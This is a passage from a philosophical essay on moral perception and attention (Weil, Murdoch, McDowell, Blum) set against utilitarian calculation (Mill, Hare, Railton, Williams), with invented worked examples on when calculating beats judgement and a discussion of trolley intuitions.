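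Morton's professor, Ruth, shows why they might not be. She felt warmly towards her student but seized on the idea that he needed reassurance and never asked what he was going through.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simone Weil* (2018), Weil based her later ethics on obligations that people discern through attention, and she criticised the language of rights because she thought rights rely on force. She also valued mathematics, especially geometry, whose proportions she thought could purify the mind. She told schoolchildren that an hour spent failing to solve a geometry problem is never wasted, because the effort of attention may one day help them give an afflicted person exactly the help he needs.

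In her notebooks, Simone Weil listed algebra with money and machinery as the three monsters of modern civilisation, because in all three a sign takes the place of the thing it stands for. The article *‘None Enters Here Unless He is a Geometer’* (2022) describes her view that geometry leads from ruthless passion to temperate perception, while algebra leads back to excess and oppression. She later qualified this view after an exchange with her brother, the mathematician André Weil.

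Weil's complaint about algebra would apply to some moral calculations, since a person can add up lives without thinking about the people living them. But the complaint is about how people use symbols, and the minister who remembers what her figures stand for can avoid the problem. Weil offered no evidence a sceptic would accept that geometry makes people kinder. She said that people can confirm such things only by first acting as though they believed them.

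### The mother-in-law

Iris Murdoch, the British philosopher and novelist, took the idea of attention from Weil. She gave her best-known example of it in *The Idea of Perfection*, an essay in The Yale Review. A mother, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but common, noisy and childish. M is a very correct person and behaves beautifully to D throughout. Murdoch asks us to suppose that the young couple have emigrated, or that D is dead, so that nothing outward can change.

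M could hold on to her grievance, but she reminds herself that she is old-fashioned, possibly snobbish and certainly jealous, and she decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and youthful rather than childish.

M's description of D changes while her behaviour, which was already good, stays the same. If Murdoch is right, the new description is more accurate. M also becomes fairer to D, whom she had been wronging in her thoughts, and would be readier to notice things about D that she would have missed with her old opinion. If D wrote from abroad to say that she was unhappy, the old M would probably read the letter as more childishness.

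The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* explains that Murdoch thought our habits of seeing largely determine our choices before we make them. Sometimes a situation looks so clear that we act without deliberating. She therefore wanted moral philosophers to study what happens between choices. She was arguing against many philosophers of the 1950s, in Oxford and in Paris, who thought that the moral life consists of free choices and that inner reflection matters only when it leads to one.

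Murdoch was pessimistic about how clearly people usually see. Gomes (2026), in *Iris Murdoch on God, Good, and the Limits of Science*, starts from her use of Freud, who described the mind as a selfish system of almost mechanical energy. On this view, the system fills our heads with consoling fantasies that keep us from seeing what is there. Murdoch asked whether any technique could redirect the energy so that people would act rightly when the moment came. Her answer was attention. She thought people can draw energy from something good outside themselves, just as believers find that prayer gives them strength they didn't have. Her example was beauty in art or nature, and Gomes adds the example of people acting when they notice what someone they love needs. A person who attends properly will see that "another man has needs and wishes as demanding as one's own", and seeing this can move them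 to act.

A determined Freudian will reply that these experiences are only the selfish energy in disguise. Gomes accepts that Murdoch can't refute this reply, but he thinks she wasn't trying to, just as Kant wasn't trying to convince someone who denied feeling bound by the moral law. That is a fair defence of her as a philosopher, but it leaves open how often attention overcomes selfishness, which is partly a question for psychologists.

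In Murdoch's story, M might have talked herself into liking D because it is more comfortable to like one's family. Murdoch admits that some people would say M deludes herself, but stipulates that M is moved by justice or love. With that stipulation, the example shows that a person can improve morally without doing anything differently, but it doesn't give M or anyone else a way to find out whether she has improved.

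### Kindness as a way of seeing

John McDowell, who drew on Murdoch, went further and argued that virtue simply is an ability to see what situations require. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) begins with the example of kindness and tells readers who doubt that it's a virtue to substitute one they prefer.

A kind person reliably behaves kindly when the situation calls for it. She does so *because* the situation calls for it, and not by blind instinct, as a lioness defends her cubs. She must therefore be aware, on each occasion, that the situation calls for it. McDowell concludes that she has a reliable sensitivity to a certain kind of requirement. People can be said to know what they reliably detect, so he calls the sensitivity "a sort of perceptual capacity". The kind person doesn't need the word "kind" and may think only that this is the thing to do.

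McDowell next asks what explains her kind acts. If she also needed the prospect of a good reputation to motivate her, her acts wouldn't show kindness, so what she sees must be her entire reason. Her sensitivity then explains all the acts that kindness is supposed to explain, and he infers that the sensitivity and the virtue are the same thing.

But a kind person must be sensitive to more than feelings. Suppose a teacher has promised Nadia the last place on a school trip, and Tom, who heard about the trip late, is in tears. A merely gentle teacher would give Tom the place, which would be wrong because Nadia has a right to it. McDowell assumes that a real virtue leads only to right conduct. A kind teacher must therefore notice rights as well as feelings, and be able to tell when a right is what matters. So nobody can be fully kind without being fair. Any other virtue might be relevant in the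 same way. McDowell concludes that nobody fully has one virtue without having them all, and that "kindness" and "fairness" are names for different uses of a single ability.

Most people know somebody who is kind but hopeless at keeping promises. McDowell can say that this person is only partly kind, which fits Morton's view that moral competence comes in degrees. But his fully virtuous person then becomes very rare, or perhaps imaginary. He says that her perceptions are reliable, but doesn't explain how far to trust the perceptions of the partly kind people who make nearly all the decisions.

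Another objection is that a person can see what kindness requires and not do it. A man may see that his friend is in trouble and needs company, and still go to a party. If he sees exactly what a kind person would see, then kindness must include something besides perception. McDowell borrows a reply from Aristotle. In a way the man sees what his friend needs, but his desire to go to the party clouds his view of it. This reply may seem designed to save the theory, since the only sign of the clouding is that he went to the party.

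McDowell defends the reply by distinguishing virtue from self-control. A self-controlled soldier weighs the danger against the reasons for staying at his post, decides he should stay, and overcomes his urge to run. A brave soldier values his life just as much, but once he sees that he must stay, the danger no longer strikes him as a reason to leave. McDowell says the reason for staying "silences" the danger rather than merely outweighing it.

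Suppose a soldier's reasons for staying count for 10 and the danger counts for 6. If he weighs them, the balance is 4 in favour of staying, but he still feels the danger as a reason to leave. If the danger is silenced, it counts for 0 here, although it would count for 6 on a day when he had nothing to protect. The man who went to the party couldn't have had this kind of perception, because he still felt drawn to the party.

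Silencing describes some decisions well. An honest accountant who turns down a bribe doesn't usually think of the money as a consideration that was narrowly outweighed. Silencing fits the school trip less well. Tom's disappointment may be no reason to break a promise to Nadia, but it is a reason to tell him gently and to look for another place, and a teacher who no longer noticed it would be less kind.

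McDowell also concedes in a note that whether courage requires facing a risk depends partly on how serious the risk is compared with what facing it could achieve. A soldier shouldn't die to fetch a forgotten rifle, for example. So the sizes of the risk and the benefit matter before the silencing happens, and the brave person stops comparing them only afterwards. A defender of calculation could accept all this and say that the brave soldier stops comparing because he has finished calculating.

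McDowell would resist that, partly because he thinks no set of rules could capture what the virtuous person knows. Still, he regards moral perception as difficult and open to argument. When two people disagree about a hard case, one may end up asking, "But don't you see?" That person can often then describe the case more skilfully or explain what the disputed concept is for, and sometimes the other comes to see it. McDowell also recommends humility, because selfish fantasy distorts everyone's perception.

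### What attention leaves out

Lawrence Blum, an American philosopher, made a more modest claim in a 1991 article, "Moral Perception and Particularity". He argued that people have to see a situation in moral terms before they can judge it, and that philosophers had written a great deal about judging but very little about seeing. In his example, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train, near a woman who is standing with two full shopping bags. John knows she is there but isn't paying her much attention, while Joan is aware that she is uncomfortable. John may have excellent principles about helping strangers, and he might offer his seat if somebody pointed out the woman's discomfort, but his principles don't help her if he doesn't notice it.

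An essay on moral perception in the magazine New Philosopher gives a similar example from a classroom. One student hears nothing unusual in a teacher's reply to a classmate, while another hears a string of small, deniable humiliations. The essay also describes how the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin explained why he should return a friend's book by appealing to more and more general principles about promises. The Danish philosopher K. E. Løgstrup thought this was absurd, because Toulmin only needed to know that his friend needed the book back.

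Løgstrup is surely right about most books. But his example is easy because nothing competes with the friend's need. If Toulmin had an exam in the morning, he could see both needs clearly and still not know what to do.

Jonna Vance and Preston Werner proposed in 2022 that this noticing is ordinary perceptual attention. They argue that people's attention tends to go to the features that make acts wrong, such as somebody's wince of pain, but they don't claim that Joan literally sees wrongness or cruelty. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, agrees that this explains how Joan notices the woman. It would also explain why she is less likely than John to be mistaken about how the woman feels, since in experiments where an arrow draws people's attention to one part of a screen, they report what appears there more accurately.

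However, Hutton thinks that attention alone can't provide moral knowledge. Some relevant facts aren't visible. To recognise a coded racist remark, for example, a listener has to know something about how people have used the phrase. Even a person who notices every wince needs some further way to tell that causing the pain was wrong, because a description of the pain doesn't by itself entail anything about right and wrong.

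His best example is Leo Tolstoy, who as a young man believed that executions could be justified if they helped society to progress. Then he watched one in Paris. When he heard the head thump into the box, he understood "not just with my intellect but with my whole being" that no theory of progress could justify it. Hutton suggests that Tolstoy's horror changed his mind. Paying attention gave him no new fact that refuted his theory, because he had always known that guillotines cut off heads. Because emotions can conflict with our beliefs, they can show us that those beliefs are mistaken.

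Emotions can also mislead us. A student who watches an amputation for the first time may feel much the same horror, and would be wrong to conclude that surgery is a crime. Hutton replies that emotions needn't be very reliable for a careful person to learn from them, as long as she pays attention to signs that a particular emotion is misplaced. Suppose 30 of her 100 angry reactions are mistaken, and she notices a reason to doubt 25 of those 30 and dismisses them. If she keeps the 70 that were justified, 70 of the 75 beliefs she ends up with are true, or about 93 per cent. The figures are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on how good she is at spotting the mistaken reactions. Someone who grew up among people with the same misplaced anger might spot none of them, and only 70 per cent of her beliefs would then be true.

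Hutton's objection is a bigger problem for Vance and Werner than for the older writers. He notes that McDowell elsewhere describes people learning to spot values through "the training of feelings", and Murdoch always wanted attention to be loving as well as accurate. Neither seems to have meant attention in the narrow sense that psychologists test with arrows. Hutton also doesn't show that feeling could replace attention. In his own account, an angry man may calm down once he notices the wry smile that shows an insult was a joke, but he has to look at the other person's face to notice it. This is roughly what Weil meant when she said that warmth of heart isn't enough.

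### Moral skill

If perception depends on experience, as Aristotle thought, perhaps people acquire it in the way they acquire other skills. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, had studied how people learn to drive and to play chess, and in the early 1990s they applied their model to ethics. It has five stages:

1. A novice follows rules that require no experience, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour.
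2. An advanced beginner also responds to signs that he can learn only from examples, such as the sound of a straining engine.
3. A competent driver has learned more signs than he can handle, so he chooses a plan that tells him which ones matter, and worries about whether he has chosen well.
4. A proficient driver sees immediately that he is taking a wet bend too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake.
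5. An expert simply slows down.

In ethics, a child might begin with the rule that she must never lie, learn from examples when a lie does no harm, and become an adult who usually knows what to say without thinking about rules. The Dreyfus brothers accepted that experts deliberate in unfamiliar situations. But they denied that reasoning from universal principles is the highest form of moral thinking, so they sided with Gilligan against Kohlberg. By their account, Amy's answer that it depends on the situation could show maturity, although someone who has learned nothing about the situation could give the same answer.

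Francisco Varela, a Chilean biologist, defended a similar view in his short book *Ethical Know-How*. He thought that philosophers study the rare moments when people don't know what to do, and ignore the many times a day when people respond well without reflecting. He drew on the ancient Chinese philosopher Mencius, who wrote that anybody who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm. Mencius thought that people become good by extending such reactions to similar situations. Varela also thought that a wise person can work out afterwards why she acted as she did, so he wasn't recommending pure spontaneity.

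Some evidence suggests that admirable people experience their decisions in this way. Narvaez and Lapsley (2005), in *The Psychological Foundations of Everyday Morality and Moral Expertise*, cite a study by Anne Colby and William Damon of people with extraordinary moral commitments. These people rarely reported agonising over what to do and said they "just knew". Narvaez and Lapsley compare this with driving and other practised skills, which people can carry out with little conscious control. But Colby and Damon chose people whom others admired, so their study can't show how many people "just knew" and were wrong.

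Julia Annas also thinks virtue resembles a skill, but she objects to leaving reasons out of it. Fridland (2017), in *Motor Skill and Moral Virtue*, quotes her remark that a child who only copied a brave role model would learn "foolish repetition". An apprentice electrician who copies his teacher's wiring exactly won't know what to do in a house with a different layout. He has to learn why the wires go where they do, and his teacher has to be able to tell him. Annas thinks a virtuous person must likewise be able to explain her reasons, although she needn't use philosophical terms or go through her reasons before she acts.

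Research in a unit for newborn babies provides a good test of this. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, describes how experienced nurses there could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses couldn't say how at first, but interviewers took them through particular cases and identified the signs they had been using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later used the findings to train new nurses.

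The nurses had the skill before they could explain it, so Annas's requirement is too strong if it means that people who can't explain their skill can't be experts. Rest and his colleagues had a similar objection to Kohlberg's interview. But Annas is right about how much an explanation adds. Until somebody put the signs into words, a new nurse could learn them only by watching many sick babies, and a doctor who doubted a colleague's hunch had nothing to examine.

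Fridland argues that practice changes what people perceive as well as what they do. She relies on studies showing that athletes pick out different information from a scene than beginners do. She suggests that people who practise doing the right thing similarly get better at spotting situations that call for it. The studies support the analogy only up to a point, because athletes improve mostly at reading the kinds of scene they have practised on. If moral perception has the same limits, a superb nurse may be no better than anyone else at noticing that she is humiliating her son. Such limits would also cast doubt on Weil's hope that practising geometry would help people to see suffering.

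### Whether moral life gives good feedback

Aristotle told people to trust the experienced, though many people repeat the same mistakes for decades. Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein mostly studied experts whose intuition he admired. They set out to find where they disagreed and ended up agreeing about when to trust an expert's intuition.

Klein and his colleagues expected his favourite experts, the commanders of firefighting crews, to compare at least two plans before acting, but the commanders usually thought of only one. They recognised the kind of fire they were dealing with, imagined carrying out the plan that came to mind, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. Kahneman's formative experience was as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell how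 each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure when he met the next candidate.

Kahneman and Klein explain the difference with two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to give reliable signs of what is happening, and people must have the chance to learn them. Burning buildings usually give some warning before they collapse, and a fire commander sees many fires. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback must be immediate and accurate. People's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

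Parts of moral life meet them fairly well. A parent who snaps at a child sees the child's face fall, and can try something different the same evening. Friends, colleagues and spouses get thousands of such lessons from each other. This is presumably why people can become good at comforting, apologising and breaking bad news, and why someone like Joan may be right to trust her impression of a tired stranger.

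Other parts hardly meet them. Ruth never learned that her student fell ill after going away. People decide only once or twice in their lives whether to move a parent into a nursing home, and they never see how the alternative would have turned out. The minister will not meet the people who would have lived if she had chosen the other programme. In a review that Kahneman and Klein discuss, the psychologist James Shanteau found expertise among chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges, but poor performance among court judges, psychiatrists and people who select staff. Shanteau was assessing professional skill, not morals, but people in the professions that did badly make decisions about others and often don't find out what became of them.

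Nurses and physicians appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were expert at some of their tasks and not at others. Moral judgement probably varies by task too. A person may be excellent with frightened patients but poor at deciding which of them should have the last bed, so it makes little sense to ask whether she has good moral judgement in general.

Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients on his ward would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and since he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. A manager who thinks an employee is lazy may make a similar mistake if he gives her only dull work and then takes her loss of interest as proof that he was right.

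A more basic problem is that moral decisions lack the clear feedback that firefighting provides. A commander who sends people into a building knows he was wrong if it collapses. A person who makes a moral decision gets feedback mostly from other people's approval or anger, and they may be mistaken too. This will teach her to be fair if her community is fair, but if it despises some of its members, she may become very skilled at despising them after decades of prompt and consistent feedback. Aristotle defended slavery even though he praised the moral perception of experienced people.

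### Telling perception from prejudice

Prejudice feels like perception to the person who holds it. Before M looked again, D's vulgarity seemed as plain to her as the colour of D's hair. Narvaez and Lapsley report the psychologist John Bargh's suggestion that we feel so certain of our impressions of people because we don't notice ourselves inferring them. The automatic processes he describes bring to mind stereotypes as well as moral concepts, so a bigot can "just know" in the same way as the people Colby and Damon studied. Experiments on bias show how common such errors are, but even rare errors would be a problem, because nobody could tell them from accurate perceptions by how they feel.

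M tried to correct her view by examining her motives. She knew she was jealous, which gave her a reason to distrust what she saw. This was sensible, but she could correct only for faults she already suspected. Murdoch traced distorted vision mainly to the selfish ego, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a section on the absence of social causes from her account. Upbringing is one such cause, since even a modest and unselfish woman can see her neighbours the way her parents taught her to.

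According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weil thought that we "read" people much as we read a page, and that our social conditions affect the meanings we find in them. In a violent place, for example, people begin to read every stranger as a threat. Weil thought we could learn to read differently, but only through a long apprenticeship that changed how we live.

Blum describes a white man, Tim, who is waiting for a taxi at a station near a black woman and her daughter. A taxi drives past them and stops for him, and he gets in, relieved. He realises only later, when he goes over what happened, that the driver probably passed them because of their race. He had seen everything he needed to see at the time, but it took some thinking, and some knowledge of how taxi drivers behave, for him to recognise the injustice.

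Tim's second look is more trustworthy than his first because he can say which facts it rests on. The taxi passed two waiting people and stopped for a man farther along. Somebody else can check those facts and suggest another explanation, perhaps that the driver had a booking. Allowing others to check a perception is a better reason to ask people to explain it than the one Annas gives. Even if a person could be an expert without explaining herself, other people would find it hard to tell her from someone who was merely sure.

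The check works better for some perceptions than for others. If Joan thinks the woman on the train is uncomfortable, she can offer her the seat and see whether she takes it. If M thinks D is common, or later that she is refreshingly simple, there is no similar test, because both descriptions mostly express M's own standards. M could at least spend more time with D, ask about her life, and see whether the new description still seems right. But that is difficult or impossible in Murdoch's example, where D has moved abroad or died.

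## The case for calculation as a standard and judgement as a guide

People often can't tell a trained perception from a prejudice by how it feels, so they need some way to check their habits of judgement. Several utilitarians have proposed calculation as this check. They hold that an act is right or wrong because of how much good and harm it does, and that calculating these amounts can show which habits people ought to have. But they think a good person usually decides without calculating. Bentham had already said that people need not go through his whole procedure before every judgement, and his successors tried to say what people should do instead.

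### Ready-made rules

In *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill answered an objection common in his day, that nobody has time to calculate the effects of an act before doing it. He replied that by the same reasoning nobody could live by Christianity, because there isn't time to read the Old and New Testaments before every decision. People have had all of human history to learn what murder and theft do to happiness, and they have passed on what they learned as ordinary moral rules. Mill compared these rules to the Nautical Almanack, a book of tables that gave the positions of the sun, moon and stars. Navigation depends on astronomy, but sailors take the almanac to sea with the calculations already done.

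Mill thought most people need to consider only the few individuals their acts affect. He reckoned that perhaps one person in a thousand can ever benefit the public on a large scale, and that people need to think about the general happiness only on those occasions. The health minister is such a person. Everyone else may still need to consider the general happiness when a rule has exceptions. Mill's example is lying to keep bad news from someone who is dangerously ill. He thought people should weigh the good of the lie against the damage to trust, and try to define the exception so that it doesn't spread.

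Comparing ordinary morality to the almanac is too generous. Astronomers calculated the almanac's tables openly, and a navigator with bad tables would soon find out. But nobody calculated the rules about property and marriage that Mill's readers grew up with, and some of those rules lasted because the people they hurt had no say. Mill knew this and thought philosophers could easily improve the accepted rules on many subjects. In his view, calculation has a larger role in revising those rules than in daily life.

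Henry Sidgwick extended the idea from rules to motives and character. He argued that if affection for particular people produces more happiness than universal benevolence, a utilitarian should prefer people to act from affection. In *The Methods of Ethics* he also considers people who cultivate virtue "to the point of moral fanaticism" and neglect everything else that happiness depends on. For example, a man might be so scrupulous about honesty that he corrects the compliments at his daughter's wedding. Sidgwick thought such cases were rare, but he held that the general happiness should determine how far anyone cultivates a virtue. The scrupulous man probably would not notice his fault by looking harder, because he sees it as a virtue.

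In 1971, Bales clearly stated a distinction that Mill and Sidgwick had relied on, between the criterion of rightness and the decision procedure. But a person who accepts this distinction still needs a way to make decisions.

### Hare's two levels and Railton's husband

The English philosopher R. M. Hare gave the most detailed procedure, in his book *Moral Thinking* (1981). At what he called the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, which they have learned so thoroughly that they feel bad about breaking them. At the critical level, they consider everyone's preferences impartially to work out which principles to have and what to do when two of them conflict. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no selfishness, who would need only critical thinking, and a "prole" incapable of it. He thought that we are all partly like both, and that we should do most of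 our critical thinking when we aren't under pressure.

A utilitarian might want people to keep a promise even when breaking it seems better. In a hypothetical example, people are tempted to break a promise on 100 occasions, and each time they think that doing so would do more good. Because the temptation distorts their estimates, they are right only 30 times. If each justified breach gains 5 units of good and each mistaken one loses 5, breaking all 100 promises gains 150 units and loses 350, so they would do better to keep every promise. Breaking only the 30 that justify it would be better still, but they would have to identify those 30 using the same distorted estimates.

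In a 1984 article, the American philosopher Peter Railton described Juan and Linda, a married couple who live in different cities and usually meet every other week. One week Linda seems low, so Juan makes an extra trip to see her. He could have sent the fare to Oxfam, which might have used it to dig a well for a drought-stricken village. Railton calls Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. Juan doesn't visit Linda in order to maximise the good, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible.

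Railton allows that the extra trip may be the wrong act, since the well might do more good than the visit. He thinks Juan may still be right to have the character that led him to make the trip. Juan can't love Linda in the way that makes their marriage valuable and also stop loving her whenever the money for a fare would do more good elsewhere. This seems right about a single trip. It's less clear how many wells Juan can pass up before he ought to reconsider, and he can't work that out from his affection for Linda.

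### Williams's two objections

Bernard Williams thought that views like these misdescribe what it is to care about somebody. In a 1976 essay, he considered a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some philosophers wanted to show that morality permits him to save her. Williams replied that a man who thinks "she's my wife, and in situations like this it's permissible to save one's wife" has had "one thought too many". His wife might reasonably have hoped that he would save her simply because she is his wife.

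A two-level theorist can agree that the man shouldn't be thinking about permissibility as he dives in. Hare and Railton both want him to have dispositions that make him go straight to his wife, and they leave it to some other time to ask whether those dispositions are good ones. Mill is in a slightly worse position, because he says that a virtuous man needn't think beyond the people concerned except to assure himself, as far as necessary, that he isn't violating anyone's rights. In Williams's case, this exception allows the man to think about permissibility after all.

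Williams, however, was talking about the man's motive when fully spelled out, not just his thoughts in the water. It seems too strict to say, as some of his readers do, that a husband has already gone wrong if he has concluded on a quiet evening that the rescue would be permissible. A doctor whose wife is waiting for the last intensive care bed ought to wonder whether he may put her first. That question is unwelcome in some situations and necessary in others, and a person who never reflects on the difference may not notice which kind he is in.

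Williams also objected that two-level views split the theorist from the agent. As a theorist, Juan values his love for Linda because people with such attachments produce more good, but as an agent he values Linda herself. Williams doubted that one person could keep these attitudes apart, because the theorist treats what the agent finds important in itself as a useful device.

Sidgwick had accepted that the standard and the guide could be split between different people. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* (2006) reprints the passage in which he concludes that secrecy may sometimes make an act right that would otherwise be wrong, and that this opinion should itself "be kept comparatively secret". Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, because an enlightened few would manage everyone else's morality.

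de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick. They think consequentialism does imply that it's sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend. They add that accepting this helps to explain how we can have good reason to be consequentialists while disapproving of some of the theory's implications. Brad Hooker answered them in *Publicity in morality*. Hooker holds that right and wrong depend on rules, and that the rules must be suitable for public acceptance.

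The split within one person seems easier to live with than Williams suggests. A mother may know that babies evolved large eyes and round cheeks because parents look after appealing babies, and love her son no less. Someone with insomnia can know that the way to fall asleep is to stop trying, and still manage to stop. The split between people is more worrying, and it should worry utilitarians too. They want calculation to correct people's habits, but if the minister calculates in secret, nobody can point out that she has forgotten the villagers.

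### When to calculate

Hare says roughly when people should think critically, but not when it's worth sitting down to estimate quantities. A simple rule follows from expected value. Let J be the rate at which unaided judgement gives the wrong decision in cases of a certain kind, and K the rate at which calculation does. Let S be the stakes, meaning how much worse a wrong decision is than a right one, and C the cost of calculating, including delay and any offence it causes. A person who relies on judgement can expect to lose J × S. A person who calculates can expect to lose K × S, and also pays C. So she should calculate when

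(J − K) × S > C.

The figures in this table are invented. In both cases the stakes are 100 and calculating costs 5.

| Decision | Judgement errs | Calculation errs | Expected loss from judging | Expected loss from calculating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A personal matter | 5% | 15% | 5 | 15 + 5 = 20 |
| An allocation among thousands | 40% | 10% | 40 | 10 + 5 = 15 |

The personal matter might be whether to phone a friend who has just lost her job or leave her alone until the weekend. Somebody who knows her well will usually get this right, and a list of estimated benefits will probably leave out whatever that person heard in her voice that morning. Since J − K is negative here, calculating would be a mistake even if it took no time or effort, and the mistake would be worse if the stakes were higher.

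For the allocation, calculation reduces the expected loss by 30, well above its cost of 5. It would no longer be worthwhile if the stakes fell below about 17, or if the calculation went wrong more than 35 per cent of the time. Experiments are needed to find out how often judgement and calculation actually go wrong.

The rule assumes that one wrong decision is as bad as another. Error rates are misleading if judgement makes many small mistakes and calculation makes a few very large ones. Suppose that calculation still errs in 10 per cent of allocations, but its typical error is a misplaced decimal point, with a loss of 500. Its expected loss is then 50 + 5 = 55, against 40 for judgement, and the minister should either trust her judgement or pay someone to check the decimal points.

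*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) similarly compares methods of moral reasoning by how much each is expected to lose relative to an ideal reasoner with unlimited resources. It distinguishes the breadth of a problem (how many people and relationships someone has to keep track of) from its depth (how far they have to trace the consequences). Nobody can do both without limit, so people who cover many cases often use shallow rules such as equal shares and reserve careful thought for a few. The paper treats rival ethical theories as methods suited to different problems. But measuring a loss requires a standard of value, and the paper assumes one: the sum of everyone's welfare and the value of people's relationships over time, with later effects counting for less. A follower of McDowell would reject that standard from the start.

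The simpler rule also depends on judgement. A manager who has to lay off 30 of her 400 staff has an allocation problem, but each dismissal is also a personal matter, and the invented figures favour opposite methods for the two. She might do best to calculate how many jobs the firm can keep and use her judgement about how to tell people, but no formula will divide the problem this way for her. She also has to guess the stakes before she calculates anything. If she tried to calculate whether calculating was worthwhile, she would first have to decide whether that calculation was worthwhile, and so on, so at some point she has to rely on judgement.

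The rule can still be useful, just as a scan is useful even though a doctor needs judgement to order one. It's probably most useful to institutions. A hospital that makes the same kind of decision every week can record the outcomes and settle once whether to use a formula, so that its staff don't have to choose a method each time.

### "Do the math, then go with your gut"

*Do the math, then burn the math and go with your gut*, a page on LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking, passes on advice it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The advice is to assign numbers and probabilities to everything relevant, work out the result, then throw it away and decide by feel. The numbers are meant to make you think through the details and notice where your opinions conflict.

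The page cites a 1906 letter by the economist Alfred Marshall as a precedent. Marshall used mathematics as a shorthand, translated the results into English, looked for examples that mattered in real life, and then burned the mathematics. If he couldn't find any, he burned the English too, which he said he had done often.

Yudkowsky's own example was choosing a flat. A tenant might have to choose between one flat at $1,200 a month and another at $1,050 that adds half an hour to her commute each way. If she works 20 days a month and values her time at $10 an hour, the extra 20 hours bring the cheaper flat to $1,250, so she should take the other. But the result disappoints her, and when she wonders why, she realises she left out that the cheaper flat is around the corner from her sister. The calculation has helped her notice the omission, even though she doesn't follow it.

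A charming letting agent could also have caused her disappointment, and then she'd have done better to trust the figures. In such cases, LessWrong's *Shut Up and Multiply* advises accepting the result of the calculation, however unappealing, if you can tell that your intuition has probably gone wrong, for instance through scope neglect, and the calculation hasn't. It advises people who can't tell which has gone wrong to go with their gut until they have more experience.

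The two pieces of advice differ only when judgement still disagrees after the calculation. If there are just two options, one method must then be right and the other wrong. Assuming the two methods make mistakes independently, we can use the invented error rates to work out how often each is right. In 100 allocations, judgement is wrong and calculation right 36 times (40% × 90%), and the reverse happens 6 times (60% × 10%). Calculation is therefore right in 36 of the 42 disagreements, or about 86 per cent. In the personal matter, judgement is right in about 77 per cent of disagreements. On these figures, a person who always defers to her judgement when unsure will do well in personal matters but badly when allocating budgets.

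These percentages describe the gut feeling she had before doing the sum. If working through the numbers has made her think of the people in distant villages, her second feeling should be more reliable than her first. If she still prefers the programme that saves 2 lives for certain, she can look for something the calculation left out. Finding nothing counts against the feeling but doesn't refute it, since the nurses in the newborn unit couldn't at first name the signs they were responding to. But she has less to notice than they did, because they were looking at babies and she has only two figures in a report.

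### Intuition as implicit evaluation

Some philosophers and psychologists think the contrast between intuition and calculation is exaggerated, because trained intuition already weighs outcomes without our noticing. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, argues against the idea that moral intuitions come from fast emotional "buttons". He cites neuroscience research that describes the emotional system as a flexible learner, which keeps updating its estimates of how good or bad the options are.

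Railton's example is a defence lawyer with overwhelming evidence who senses that she is losing the jury. She gives up her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart, and wins. Greene (2017) retells the story in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* and points out that she succeeds through a long exchange between her reasoning and feelings she can't fully explain. Because the example is fictional, it can illustrate Railton's theory but not confirm it.

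In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) compares moral intuition to a native speaker's sense that a sentence sounds wrong. The speaker has learned an enormous amount about the language but may not be able to state any of it, and the expert the Dreyfus brothers describe would be in the same position. On Railton's account, both have learned a model of how things work and what matters, and their intuitions summarise what that model predicts.

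The psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed in 2013 that many moral intuitions come from a simpler kind of learning, in which a person attaches a value directly to an action because of how it has turned out before. Railton illustrates this with his own habit of flipping the light switch at the top of the cellar stairs. Flipping it has always given him light, so he now does it without thinking, even when he is going down to replace the burned-out bulb and knows that nothing will happen.

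Cushman used this to explain a well-known puzzle. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Most people think you should pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one, but that you shouldn't push a large man off a footbridge to stop it, though this too would kill one and save five. Cushman argued that shoving people has nearly always turned out badly, so the thought of it feels bad whatever the result, while few people have any experience of pulling trolley levers. He and his colleagues had also found that people dislike performing pretend harms, such as hammering a trouser leg they know contains only a plastic pipe.

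If Cushman is right, these learned values resemble Mill's almanac. They store the results of past experience so that people don't have to work them out again, but they mislead when circumstances change. This would explain why habits are usually a good guide and why people should occasionally recalculate.

Railton thinks the intuition against pushing the man off the footbridge is more than habit. Philosophers have thought about trolleys for decades and the push still seems wrong to them, whereas he would stop flipping a switch that no longer worked after a few weeks. He tried new cases on his ethics students. In one, you could save the five by beckoning to a large man, who would step onto the track and stop the trolley with his body. In another, you could wave the five off the track, but a bystander would misunderstand and step in front of the trolley. The gestures are nearly the same, and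 neither involves force. Yet 58 per cent of the class said not to beckon, and 87 per cent said to wave.

Railton suspects that the students were judging what sort of person could do such a thing. Of those he asked, 78 per cent said they would trust a friend less for pushing the man, and none would trust the friend more, although 41 per cent of the class had said that pushing was right. These were informal polls of about 40 students at a time, and the students saw one another's results. The polls suggest that the students were responding to something subtler than a dislike of shoving, but they don't show that this response is correct.

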